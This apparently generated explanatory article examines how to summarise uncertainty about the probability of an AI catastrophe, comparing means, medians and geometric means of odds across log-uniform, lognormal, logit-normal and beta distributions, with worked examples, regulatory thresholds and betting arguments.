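# Mean and median estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe

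## Being uncertain about a probability, and the ways to summarise it

Researchers, forecasters and company executives often estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a very bad outcome, a number many people call p(doom). Most of them mean human extinction, though some include the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the death of a large part of it. The term has no fixed definition or date, so an estimate means little unless its author specifies the outcome and the period.

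Many people who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe are unsure of it by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They can report the mean, which is the average of the values they find credible, weighted by credibility, or the median, which the true figure is as likely to exceed as to fall below. Both are valid summaries of the same belief. They are nearly equal when the uncertainty is narrow, but when it covers several orders of magnitude, the mean can be twenty or more times the median.

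### How a probability can itself be uncertain

*The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty in quantifying*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a coin that is either fair or weighted to land heads 75% of the time. Someone who finds the two possibilities equally credible should put the probability of heads on the next toss at 62.5%, halfway between 50% and 75%. A few hundred tosses would show which coin it is. If it is fair, the chance of heads on each toss is still 50%, and studying the coin further won't reduce that uncertainty.

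Risk analysts call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, because it comes from lack of knowledge, and the second aleatory, from the Latin word for dice. The distinction is partly a matter of convenience. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classes an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and as aleatory if not. The two kinds can also occur together. Engineers treat the wind on a building as random, but they use a limited historical record to estimate how random it is. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* points out that their model of the chance part is therefore itself uncertain.

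The classic formal treatment comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They use "frequency" for the measurable result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. Two questions about a coin then come apart. One can ask for the probability of heads on the next toss, and the answer is a single number. Or one can ask what share of 10,000 tosses will land heads, and the answer is a whole curve $p(\phi)$, which shows how credible each possible share $\phi$ is. The first answer follows from the second:

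$$P(\text{heads}) = \int_0^1 \phi \, p(\phi)\, d\phi$$

That integral is the mean of the curve. The curve cannot be recovered from its mean alone, which is one reason Kaplan and Garrick wrote that "a single number is not a big enough concept" to communicate risk.

For AI, the hypotheses are about questions such as how hard it is to make an advanced system pursue the aims its designers intended, or how easily such a system could gain the means to do great harm. A person may think that extinction is very unlikely if the technical problem is easy and quite likely if it is hard, but have little idea which is true. That person then has a spread of values for the probability of extinction.

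Nobody can repeat the coming century, as they could a coin toss, and count how often it ends in extinction. Aven (2010) describes a common practice of treating repeatable and unique situations differently. Where similar situations recur, analysts put subjective probabilities over the possible values of an unknown chance; for a unique situation, the probability is simply a degree of belief. On that reading, it is odd to speak of the "true" probability of an AI catastrophe. Kaplan and Garrick avoid this problem with a thought experiment in which people take the same course of action many times and count how often each scenario occurs. The idea of hypotheses doesn't require this imagined repetition. Each value in the spread is the risk that would remain if a particular account of the world were correct, and the spread shows how credible the assessor finds each account.

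The same overall probability can be described with different spreads. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on this kind of uncertainty, illustrated this with urns and a 10% overall chance of drawing a dangerous ball. That chance might be described equally well as a 50% chance of facing a 9.9% risk and a 50% chance of facing a 10.1% risk, or as a 10% chance of facing a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of facing a 0.1% risk. The mean is 10% in both descriptions, but the median is about 10% in the first and 0.1% in the second. If the hypotheses were so detailed that each one settled the outcome, every value would be 0% or 100%, and anyone whose mean was below 50% would have a median of zero. So a median of this kind has a definite meaning only if the assessor states which facts they treat as unknown and which they leave to chance. The mean is the same however they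 divide them.

Whether a risk is epistemic also affects how it adds up over time. Suppose that running some AI system for a month carries a 5% chance of destroying the world. The LessWrong post retracts an earlier calculation by the same author, which compounded that risk over five years to get about 95%, or $1 - 0.95^{60}$. If the 5% instead reflects uncertainty about whether the system is entirely safe or will destroy everything on the first day, running it for five years carries the same 5% risk as running it for one day. Commenters on the post added that compounding requires each month's risk to be independent of the others, and that a risk arising from pure ignorance can sometimes meet this condition. Converting a risk "per year" into a risk "in total" therefore requires some view of where the uncertainty lies.

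### Five values and their averages

A hypothetical assessor is estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The assessor can think of five accounts of the situation and finds them equally credible. They imply risks of 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The table shows how much each value adds to the mean when weighted by one fifth.

| Risk under the hypothesis | Contribution to the mean (percentage points) | Share of the mean |
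|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.0002 | 0.009% |
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 9% |
| 10% | 2 | 90% |

The contributions add up to a mean of 2.2%. The median, or middle value, is 0.1%, so the mean is 22 times as large. One hypothesis, to which the assessor gives a credence of 20%, accounts for 90% of the mean. Distributions like this are heavy-tailed, in the sense that a small share of high values makes up most of the average. The smooth curves that analysts usually prefer to a handful of points can also be heavy-tailed.

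A percentile is the value below which a given share of the distribution lies, so the median is the 50th percentile. With only five values here, the percentiles jump from one value to the next. The 10th percentile is 0.001% and the 90th is 10%. The mean of 2.2% is higher than four of the five values, so the assessor can consistently report a risk of 2.2% while thinking it 80% likely that the correct account of the world implies a smaller risk.

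Two further averages come up often in writing on AI risk. The geometric mean of $n$ values is the $n$-th root of their product. For the five values it is 0.1%, the middle value, because they are evenly spaced powers of ten. The geometric mean has a flaw when applied directly to probabilities, which the commenter who described the urns also showed in the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, using coins. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the next coin lands heads 99% of the time or 1% of the time. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is just under 10% for heads and the same for tails, but the probabilities of heads and tails should add up to 100%.

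The usual repair is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it fails to happen, $p/(1-p)$, so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. One takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts the result back:

$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

For the coins this gives 50%, as it should. For the five values it gives 0.102%, almost the same as the plain geometric mean, because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when small.

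The averages respond differently to changes in the highest and lowest values. If the assessor raises the top value from 10% to 20%, the mean rises from 2.2% to 4.2% and the median doesn't change. If the assessor instead lowers the bottom value from 0.001% to a ten-thousandth of that, the median doesn't change and the mean barely does, but the geometric mean drops from 0.1% to about 0.016%. A bottom value of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other four values were. The mean therefore mostly reflects the assessor's opinion of the worst hypotheses, while the geometric mean depends just as much on how extreme the reassuring ones are.

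### One person's doubt and many people's disagreement

All five values above belong to one person, but a chart of "the distribution of AI risk" may instead show the answers of many people, each of whom gave one number. *Average probabilities, not log odds* compares the two cases. In one, a person would bet on an event at 1 to 99 and against it at 1 to 9, and so places its probability somewhere between 1% and 10%. In the other, two experts have answered 1% and 10%, and the person has no idea which of them to trust. A formula for averaging the two numbers gives the same result in both cases.

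*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has charts of the first kind. It presents nine risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks at three levels of AI capability. For each combination, it plots a curve of the epistemic uncertainty about the mean annual risk, based on expert judgement. Chance variation from year to year has already been averaged out, so the width of each curve reflects only lack of knowledge. In almost all the models, the curves flatten as AI capability rises, which means this uncertainty grows.

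Some assessors give only a range. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, suggest that an evaluator who is unsure whether a model's chance of producing false information is 40% could state it as between 25% and 50%. This is more candid than a single number, but the range has no mean or median unless the assessor also states how credible the values within it are.

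The second kind of chart shows disagreement between people, and people disagree widely about AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses that range from 0% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who have both long written on the dangers of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano are both at about 50%. Each of these people could be fully confident in their own guess. Five people who were each certain of a different one of the five values would produce the same chart as the single doubtful assessor. Conversely, people who were each unsure by four orders of magnitude might all give 1% when pressed for a number, and their chart would show no spread.

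The difference matters because disagreement between people contains information that one person's doubt does not. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same assessment. If they are right, a gap between two experts is a sign that one has seen or weighed something the other has not. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly cites work by Field (2025) that traces part of the experts' disagreement to how familiar each is with the main arguments about AI safety. Anyone who pools several people's estimates into a single figure has to decide how to interpret their disagreement, and the best average for pooling may not be the best one for summarising one's own doubt.

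One person's uncertainty about a probability is easy to confuse with disagreement between people. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people about the steps that might lead to an out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people across the board) permanently disempowering humanity. The questions assumed that someone builds AGI and set no end date. He combined the answers into one distribution and concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That conclusion describes one person's uncertainty about which world we live in, but he derived it from differences between respondents. Respondents could not enter a distribution, and some told Bates that a single number could not express what they believed, for instance because their belief had two separate peaks. Each answer was therefore a summary, and the data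 don't show whether a given respondent gave something closer to a mean or a median.

### Setting a summary against a threshold

People usually need a single number to make a decision, and they often decide using a tolerance threshold, which is a stated probability of harm, per year or in total, above which a regulator or company judges an activity unacceptable. Suppose a regulator refuses any project with more than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the invented assessor is advising on one. The regulator would refuse the project based on the assessor's mean of 2.2%, but not based on the median of 0.1%. Both figures would be acceptable at a threshold of 5%, and neither would be at 0.05%. The choice of summary changes the decision only when the threshold falls between the median and the mean.

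Older industries have had to settle which summary to use. The staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained that its safety goals for reactors account for uncertainty implicitly, because they refer to the mean of the probability distribution (NRC, 1999). AI law is less settled. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but no official document yet sets out how to calculate it. A cautious assessor might report an upper percentile of the probability of harm, while one who wanted to avoid needless regulation might report a lower one. For the five values above, that could mean 10% or 0.001%. Gasiola and colleagues call it "risk hacking" when a company picks whichever interpretation suits it, and they propose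 requiring estimates under several interpretations at once.

Kaplan and Garrick distrusted the practice of judging a risk by comparing one number with a threshold. They argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a sensible person accepts a risk only for its benefits, and only if there is no safer way to get them. On their view, a threshold is at best shorthand for a fuller comparison of options, and reducing a curve to one number discards most of what the analyst knew. Regulators use thresholds anyway, partly because a fuller comparison is hard to write into a rule. Someone then has to choose which summary, such as the mean or the median, to compare with the threshold. It would be useful to know how often that choice would change the result for the estimates of AI catastrophe that people actually give.

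## How far the mean lies above the median in standard distributions

The gap between an assessor's mean and median depends on how wide the uncertainty is and on the shape of the distribution the assessor chooses. When the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, two common choices are the log-uniform distribution, which gives every order of magnitude within its range the same weight, and the lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses both to estimate how many detectable civilisations the Milky Way contains, and reports a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. The gap for an AI catastrophe can never be that large, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but it arises in the same way.

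### Equal weight for every order of magnitude

Suppose an assessor thinks that the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 lies between one in a million and 10%, and would be no more surprised to find it in one order of magnitude of that range than in another. A log-uniform distribution on the range $[a, b]$ expresses this belief. Its density at a probability $p$ is

$$f(p) = \frac{1}{p \,\ln(b/a)}, \qquad a \le p \le b$$

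To get the mean, one multiplies each value by its density and integrates, and the $p$ cancels:

$$\text{mean} = \int_a^b p \cdot \frac{1}{p\,\ln(b/a)}\, dp = \frac{b-a}{\ln(b/a)}$$

The median is $\sqrt{ab}$, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale. For this assessor, $\ln(b/a)$ is 11.5, so the mean is 0.87%, which is 27 times the median of 0.032%.

Because $p$ cancels out of the integral, slices of the range with equal width add equal amounts to the mean. The slice from 1% to 2% adds as much as the slice from 9% to 10%, although the assessor considers the first more than six times as likely. The top order of magnitude, from 1% to 10%, takes up nine tenths of the width of the range, so it supplies 90% of the mean while holding only 20% of the weight. The next order of magnitude down supplies 9%, and the remaining three together supply less than 1%.

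The mean itself is not close to 10%. It is at the 79th percentile, so the assessor thinks there is a 21% chance that the true figure is higher. It is a little over one order of magnitude below the upper end, because the mean is roughly $b$ divided by $\ln(b/a)$ when $a$ is tiny compared with $b$. That divisor grows slowly, from 6.9 for a range of three orders of magnitude to 11.5 for five and 23 for ten.

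The mean also depends on how the assessor distributes probability near the top of the range. The assessor with five equally credible values, from 0.001% to 10%, had a mean of 2.2% and a median of 0.1%. A log-uniform distribution between the same two ends has the same median but a mean of only 1.1%, because it spreads a quarter of its probability between 1% and 10%, while the five-value version puts a fifth at exactly 10%.

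### A bell curve on a logarithmic scale

The log-uniform distribution has hard edges. The assessor above gives some weight to 9.9% and none at all to 10.1%, and few people's beliefs stop so abruptly. The lognormal distribution tails off gradually instead. A quantity is lognormal if its natural logarithm follows a normal bell curve, with some centre $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The median is $e^\mu$. The mean takes one more step, in which one completes the square in the exponent:

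$$\text{mean} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^x \,\frac{e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, dx = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-(x-\mu-\sigma^2)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, dx$$

The last integral is the area under a bell curve of the same width whose centre has moved up by $\sigma^2$, and that area is 1. So

$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

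In a lognormal distribution, the ratio of mean to median is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The ratio depends only on $\sigma$, and doubling $\sigma$ raises it to its fourth power. The logarithm of the mean is $\sigma^2/2$ above the logarithm of the median, or $\sigma/2$ standard deviations. The mean is therefore at the percentile $\Phi(\sigma/2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above its centre.

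Few people think in terms of $\sigma$, but many can give a 5th and a 95th percentile. In a lognormal distribution, these lie $1.645\sigma$ on either side of the median on a log scale, so each order of magnitude between them adds 0.70 to $\sigma$. The table compares lognormal and log-uniform distributions with the same ratio between the two percentiles.

| Orders of magnitude between 5th and 95th percentiles | $\sigma$ of the lognormal | Lognormal: mean ÷ median | Lognormal: percentile of the mean | Log-uniform: mean ÷ median | Log-uniform: percentile of the mean |
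|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 76th | 2.5 | 68th |
| 3 | 2.10 | 9.1 | 85th | 6.0 | 73rd |
| 4 | 2.80 | 50 | 92nd | 16 | 77th |
| 5 | 3.50 | 457 | 96th | 47 | 80th |

(The log-uniform range from one in a million to 10% falls between the last two rows, because 4.5 of its five orders of magnitude lie between its 5th and 95th percentiles.)

When the 5th and 95th percentiles are two orders of magnitude apart, the lognormal and log-uniform distributions have similar ratios of mean to median. When they are five orders apart, the lognormal ratio is about ten times the log-uniform one, although both distributions have the same median, 5th percentile and 95th percentile. The difference comes from values above the 95th percentile, which supply 40% of the lognormal mean at two orders of magnitude and 97% at five. Most people have given little thought to the shape of their distribution that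 far out, so at the wider ranges their mean depends heavily on which distribution they use.

The lognormal mean passes the 95th percentile when $\sigma/2$ exceeds 1.645, or $\sigma$ exceeds 3.29, which makes the range wider than about 4.7 orders of magnitude. Beyond that point, the assessor thinks their own mean is more than 95% likely to be too high. Holding both views is consistent, as it was for the five values. A log-uniform distribution would have to cover about 39 orders of magnitude before its mean passed the 95th percentile.

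Engineers deal with smaller gaps between the mean and the median. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a guide for NASA analysts by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, describes the spread of a lognormal by its error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. Its example is a component with a reported failure rate of 50 per million hours. If 50 is the median, the mean is 62 with an error factor of 3 and 122 with an error factor of 9. If 50 is the mean, the median is 40 with an error factor of 3 and 20 with an error factor of 9. An error factor of 9 puts the 5th and 95th percentiles just under two orders of magnitude apart, and an error factor of 100 puts them four orders apart.

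Britton and his co-authors worry that analysts often treat a component's reported failure rate as the mean without a strong reason. If the analyst then widens the uncertainty while keeping that mean, most of the curve shifts down, and the component can look safer because less is known about it. They recommend treating the reported rate as the median by default. In a hypothetical choice between an established design and a new one with a backup, they found that which design looked safer depended on whether the analyst treated the reported rates as means, medians or modes (the peaks of the curves).

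The same ambiguity is much larger for AI. Suppose someone estimates the probability as "0.1%, give or take two orders of magnitude" and has a lognormal distribution in mind. If 0.1% is their median, the formula gives a mean of 5%. If it is their mean, their median is 0.002%.

### The effect of the upper limit of 1

A lognormal variable can take any positive value, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Idaho National Laboratory's *Distributions*, a reference page for software that analyses reactor reliability, treats this mismatch as negligible if almost all of the lognormal's weight lies between 0 and 1. That rule is sensible for percentiles, but it can fail badly for the mean.

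Suppose an assessor's median for extinction by 2100 is 0.1% and $\sigma$ is 3.5, a range of about five orders of magnitude. The formula gives a mean of $0.001 \times e^{6.125}$, or 46%. Only about 2.4% of this curve lies above 1, the highest possible probability, but that part contributes 94% of the mean. The bell curve in the second integral of the derivation above is centred at $\mu + \sigma^2$, so half of the mean comes from values above the median times $e^{\sigma^2}$. Here, that is a "probability" of about 209, or 20,900%.

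The simplest fix is to set every value above 1 equal to 1. The values below 1 then contribute 2.9 percentage points to the mean and the capped ones 2.4, so the mean is 5.3% instead of 46%. Discarding the values above 1 and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 100% gives a mean of 3.0%.

In *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis*, Collier and Reistle (2024) modeled the probability of an event with a lognormal distribution that had a mean of 0.5 and an error factor of 5. Discarding the values above 1 lowered the mean to 0.33. They say that 24% of the distribution was above 1, but their parameters imply about 12%, which is consistent with the mean of 0.33. They add that modeling a probability with a distribution that needs frequent truncation is generally bad practice.

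The two repairs also imply different beliefs. Capping moves all the weight above 1 to exactly 1, so in the example the assessor would be giving a 2.4% chance to a world where AI is sure to cause extinction by 2100. Discarding treats that weight as a by-product of the formula that the assessor never meant. Anyone who uses a lognormal for a wide uncertainty about a probability has to choose between the two, and the choice should depend on whether they hold the belief that capping implies.

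### Distributions that stay between 0 and 1

A distribution whose values cannot exceed 1 is usually a better starting point. The logit-normal distribution, which Idaho National Laboratory calls logistic-normal, applies the bell curve to the logarithm of the odds, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, instead of the logarithm of the probability. Odds run from zero to infinity, so every point on the bell curve corresponds to a possible probability. The median is $e^\mu/(1+e^\mu)$, and the other percentiles convert in the same way. The logit-normal and the lognormal are nearly the same when the probability is small, because the odds are then almost equal to it, but they differ once values of about 10% or more have noticeable weight.

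The mean of a logit-normal has no simple formula and must be computed numerically. The table compares this mean, for a median of 0.1%, with the results of the lognormal formula and the capped version. For the logit-normal, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the log odds.

| Range in orders of magnitude | $\sigma$ | Mean from the lognormal formula | Mean with values above 1 set to 1 | Mean of the logit-normal |
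|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| 3 | 2.10 | 0.91% | 0.85% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 2.80 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 3.50 | 46% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

The formula works well when the range spans two orders of magnitude and is acceptable at three. At four, it gives a ratio at least twice as high as the alternatives do, even though only 0.7% of the lognormal curve lies above 1. At five, it gives a ratio of 457, which is about nine to eleven times too high and not credible for a median of this size. The mean is still far above the median, though. The logit-normal mean in the last row is 40 times the median and sits at the 86th percentile.

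Another way to keep the probability below 1 is to put the lognormal on a rate and convert the rate into a probability. If catastrophes arrive at an average rate of $r$ per century, the chance of at least one in a century is $1 - e^{-r}$. For a given median and $\sigma$, the resulting mean always falls between those in the last two columns of the table. Sandberg and colleagues used this conversion for the share of habitable planets on which life arises. They gave the rate a median of one event per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The share then had a median of 63% and a mean of 50%, because the uncertainty was so wide that almost all the probability lay close to 0 or 1.

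The mean of a logit-normal distribution is above the median if the median is below 50%, and below it if the median is above 50%. With this distribution, someone whose median for an AI catastrophe is 90% would give a lower estimate by reporting the mean.

The limit of 1 also restricts how large the ratio can be under any distribution. Half of the weight lies at or below the median $m$, and the other half cannot lie above 1, so

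$$\text{mean} \le \frac{1+m}{2}$$

The mean can be up to about 500 times a median of 0.1%, about 50 times a median of 1%, and only 5.5 times a median of 10%. Someone whose median is around 10% or higher therefore can't have a mean twenty times as large, whatever distribution they choose. Very large ratios require a low median and wide uncertainty.

The beta distribution also stays between 0 and 1 and is common in reliability work. Its density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. An analyst who has a beta distribution for a component's chance of failing, and then sees $x$ failures in $n$ trials, adds $x$ to $\alpha$ and $n - x$ to $\beta$. The sum $\alpha + \beta$ therefore acts like the number of trials behind the analyst's estimate, and a larger sum gives a narrower curve.

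Two beta distributions can have the same mean and very different medians. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, the mean is 9.1% and the median is 6.7%. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the mean is still 9.1%, but the median is 0.098%. The first distribution represents as much information as 11 trials would give, and the second as much as just over one trial.

The second curve resembles a log-uniform distribution, since each order of magnitude has only 1.26 times the weight of the one below it. Unlike a log-uniform, it has no lower limit above zero. Its 5th percentile is about one in ten trillion, so an assessor who chose it for its convenient formula would also be claiming a 5% chance that the risk is smaller than that, which hardly anybody believes about AI.

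### Which end of the range moves which figure

The assessor usually has to guess both ends of the range. The table shows how much each guess affects the result, starting from a log-uniform distribution between one in a million and 10% and changing one end at a time.

| Range | Median | Mean | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million to 10% | 0.032% | 0.87% | 27 |
| One in a billion to 10% | 0.001% | 0.54% | 543 |
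| One in a million to 50% | 0.071% | 3.8% | 54 |

Lowering the bottom by a factor of 1,000 divides the median by 32 but the mean by only 1.6. Raising the top from 10% to 50% multiplies the median by 2.2 and the mean by 4.4. The median is $\sqrt{ab}$, so multiplying either end by a given factor multiplies the median by the square root of that factor. The mean is almost proportional to the top and depends on the bottom only through a logarithm.

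If two people agree that the risk could be as high as 10% but disagree about whether it could be as low as one in a billion, their medians will be far apart but their means will be close. If they disagree about whether the risk could be 50%, their means will differ more than their medians. An assessor who wants to report a mean should therefore put most effort into estimating the upper end, though there may be no good evidence about it.

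Lumina, a company that makes modelling software, found an extreme case when it rebuilt the model of the number of civilisations in the Milky Way. It couldn't tell from the paper which of two descriptions of the origin of life had produced the published results, so it tried both. The descriptions differ mainly in how much weight they give to life being almost impossibly rare. Under one, the number of civilisations had a median of 1.8 and a mean of 27.8 million. Under the other, the median was about $10^{-66}$ and the mean was 8.9 million. The means differed only by a factor of about three, although the medians differed by 66 orders of magnitude.

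The factor of three arises because the share of planets with life cannot exceed 1, so the two descriptions can differ at the top only in how much weight they put near 1. That weight is about half under the first description and about 16% under the second. Lumina thought both descriptions implausibly wide and also tried a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10 for this share, which gave a median of 170 civilisations and a mean of 5 million. All three means are within a factor of six of each other.

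The lognormal can break this pattern. Suppose an assessor sets its 5th and 95th percentiles at 0.001% and 10%. The median is then 0.1%, and the formula gives a mean of 5.0%. If the assessor becomes more open to reassuring hypotheses and lowers the 5th percentile to 0.0001%, while leaving the 95th at 10%, the median falls to 0.032%, as it should, but the mean rises to 14%.

The lognormal is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so stretching its lower half also stretches its upper half. The 95th percentile stays fixed, but the curve extends further beyond it, and most of the mean comes from that region. Lowering the lower percentile therefore raises the mean whenever the two percentiles are more than about 2.35 orders of magnitude apart. If the assessor caps values above 1 at 1, the mean rises only from 2.5% to 2.7%, so most of the increase comes from impossible probabilities. The mean still rises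 when it should fall, however. Someone who gives only two percentiles and lets software fit a lognormal should check what the curve implies above the 95th percentile before using its mean.

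## Which number answers the question "how likely is it?"

Suppose an assessor's belief about the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 is log-uniform between one in a million and 10%. Its mean is 0.87% and its median is 0.032%. If a government minister asks the assessor how likely extinction is, the only answer consistent with the laws of probability is the mean. The median and the full distribution help with other questions, mostly about what the assessor might learn and what to do about it.

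### The argument from total probability

The assessor starts by listing the accounts of the world that could be true, such as "the technical problem is easy" and "the technical problem is hard". The list must be exhaustive and the accounts mutually exclusive, so that exactly one is true. The assessor can add an "other" category to cover anything forgotten, as Kaplan and Garrick recommend for lists of accident scenarios. The analyst then has to estimate how probable that category is, and can always use the evidence that no scenario in it has happened yet.

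Next, the assessor gives each hypothesis $H_i$ a credence $w_i$, and the credences add up to 1. Each hypothesis also implies a probability $p_i$ of the catastrophe $C$, the one the assessor would give on learning that $H_i$ was true. If the catastrophe happens, exactly one hypothesis is true at the time. Its probability is therefore the sum of the probabilities of "$C$ and $H_1$", "$C$ and $H_2$" and so on, each of which equals $w_i p_i$:

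$$P(C) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

This is the law of total probability, and its right-hand side is the mean. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, reached the same conclusion for failures of nuclear power plants. He called $p_i$ a "definitive" number, one that a person would adopt as their probability if they knew it. For a single occurrence, he wrote, consistency requires using the mean of the definitive number's distribution, "not the median as is sometimes suggested". He added that anyone deciding without further information must also use the mean.

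Someone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to reject a premise. They might doubt that a probability can itself have a probability. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so no observation could confirm that its chance was 3%, and it is unclear what a credence in "the chance is 3%" would be about. Pearl, in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987), answers this with an idea from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. A person is unsure of a probability when they know of other facts, which Pearl calls contingencies, that may well be true and would change it substantially. His example is a coin from a disreputable gambler, which is 80% likely to be fair, 10% likely to land heads 60% of the time and 10% likely to land heads 40% of the time. The credences here are about what the gambler did to the coin, which is an ordinary fact. *Higher Order Probabilities*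 makes a similar but more general claim, that an ordinary joint distribution over all the unknowns can always replace probabilities of probabilities.

A more serious doubt is about using exact credences. Many people would rather bet on an urn that holds 50 black and 50 white balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whether they are betting on black or on white. No exact credences can justify both preferences. The preference when betting on black implies that black is less than 50% likely in the unknown urn, and the preference when betting on white implies the same for white, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and they disagree about whether it is irrational.

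The median also depends on the weights, however, so giving up exact credences does not justify using it. Suppose an assessor thinks the risk is 10% if the technical problem is hard and 0.1% if it is easy, and will only say that their credence in "hard" is between 40% and 60%. Their mean is then between about 4% and 6%, while their median could be either 0.1% or 10%.

### Testing the averages with bets

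In the earlier example, a fair coin selects a coin with either a 99% or a 1% chance of heads. In 1,000 runs, about 500 would use the 99% coin and produce about 495 heads, and about 500 would use the 1% coin and produce about 5. About half of all runs would end in heads, which matches the mean of 50%. The geometric mean of odds also gives 50%, because the two coins' odds (99:1 and 1:99) are reciprocals, so this example doesn't distinguish between the two averages. The median isn't unique, since any value between 1% and 99% has half the weight on each side.

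The mean and the geometric mean of odds differ in an uneven example. Suppose an assessor finds it equally credible that the risk of some catastrophe, one that would leave survivors, is 50% or 0.01%. The mean is about 25%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 1%. If the assessor treats 1% as the probability, they should be willing to sell a $1 ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens. But their own credences imply an average payout of about $25, so they expect to lose about $24 on each ticket.

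A pair of bets can guarantee the assessor a loss even though the catastrophe can happen only once, so the argument against their price doesn't depend on long-run averages. This works as long as people can find out afterwards which hypothesis was true. By the assessor's own credences, there is a 25% probability that the 50% hypothesis is true and the catastrophe happens, so they should also be willing to pay $25 for a ticket that pays $100 in that case. A rival buys the ordinary ticket from them for $1, sells them this combination ticket for $25, and is $24 ahead. If the catastrophe happens and the 50% hypothesis is true, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If it happens and the 0.01% hypothesis is true, only the rival's ticket pays. If it doesn't happen, neither ticket pays. The assessor loses at least $24 in every case, and could have avoided this only by charging at least $25 for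 the ordinary ticket.

A summary that is too low can also make people refuse good bets. Another example from the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* involves a fair coin and a coin that lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal credence in each. The player wins $80 if both land heads and loses $20 otherwise. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so the mean is 25% and the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a 9% chance, so anyone who relied on it would expect to lose $11 on average and refuse the bet.

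Forecasters usually compete for a score instead of money. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an assessor with several hypotheses, the expected penalty is

$$\sum_i w_i \left[ p_i (1-q)^2 + (1-p_i)\, q^2 \right] = m(1-q)^2 + (1-m)\,q^2$$

where $m$ is the mean. The hypotheses affect the result only through $m$, and the penalty is smallest at $q = m$. In the uneven example, a forecast of 25% has an expected penalty of 0.19 and a forecast of 1% has one of 0.25. The logarithmic score, another common rule, also favours the mean. Bates suggested in a footnote to *Dissolving AI Risk* that scoring rules would favour the geometric mean of odds, and withdrew the remark when a commenter questioned it.

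The other averages would win a different contest. Suppose a judge knew which hypothesis was true and penalised the assessor for the distance between their report and the risk under that hypothesis. The best report would then be the median. If the penalty were the squared distance in log odds, it would be the geometric mean of odds. Both are therefore sensible guesses at the definitive number, but the minister asked about the catastrophe, and no judge will ever announce the definitive number. (The geometric mean of odds has a better claim as a way to pool the forecasts of several people, which is a separate problem.)

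### Medians of separate pathways do not add up

Suppose AI could cause human extinction by 2100 through an engineered pathogen, a war that automated weapons escalate, or a system that deliberately kills everyone, and that at most one of these can happen. Three equally credible hypotheses each assign a 30% probability to a different pathway and 0% to the other two.

| Pathway | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Median | Mean |
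|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| War | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Deliberate elimination | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| Any of the three | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

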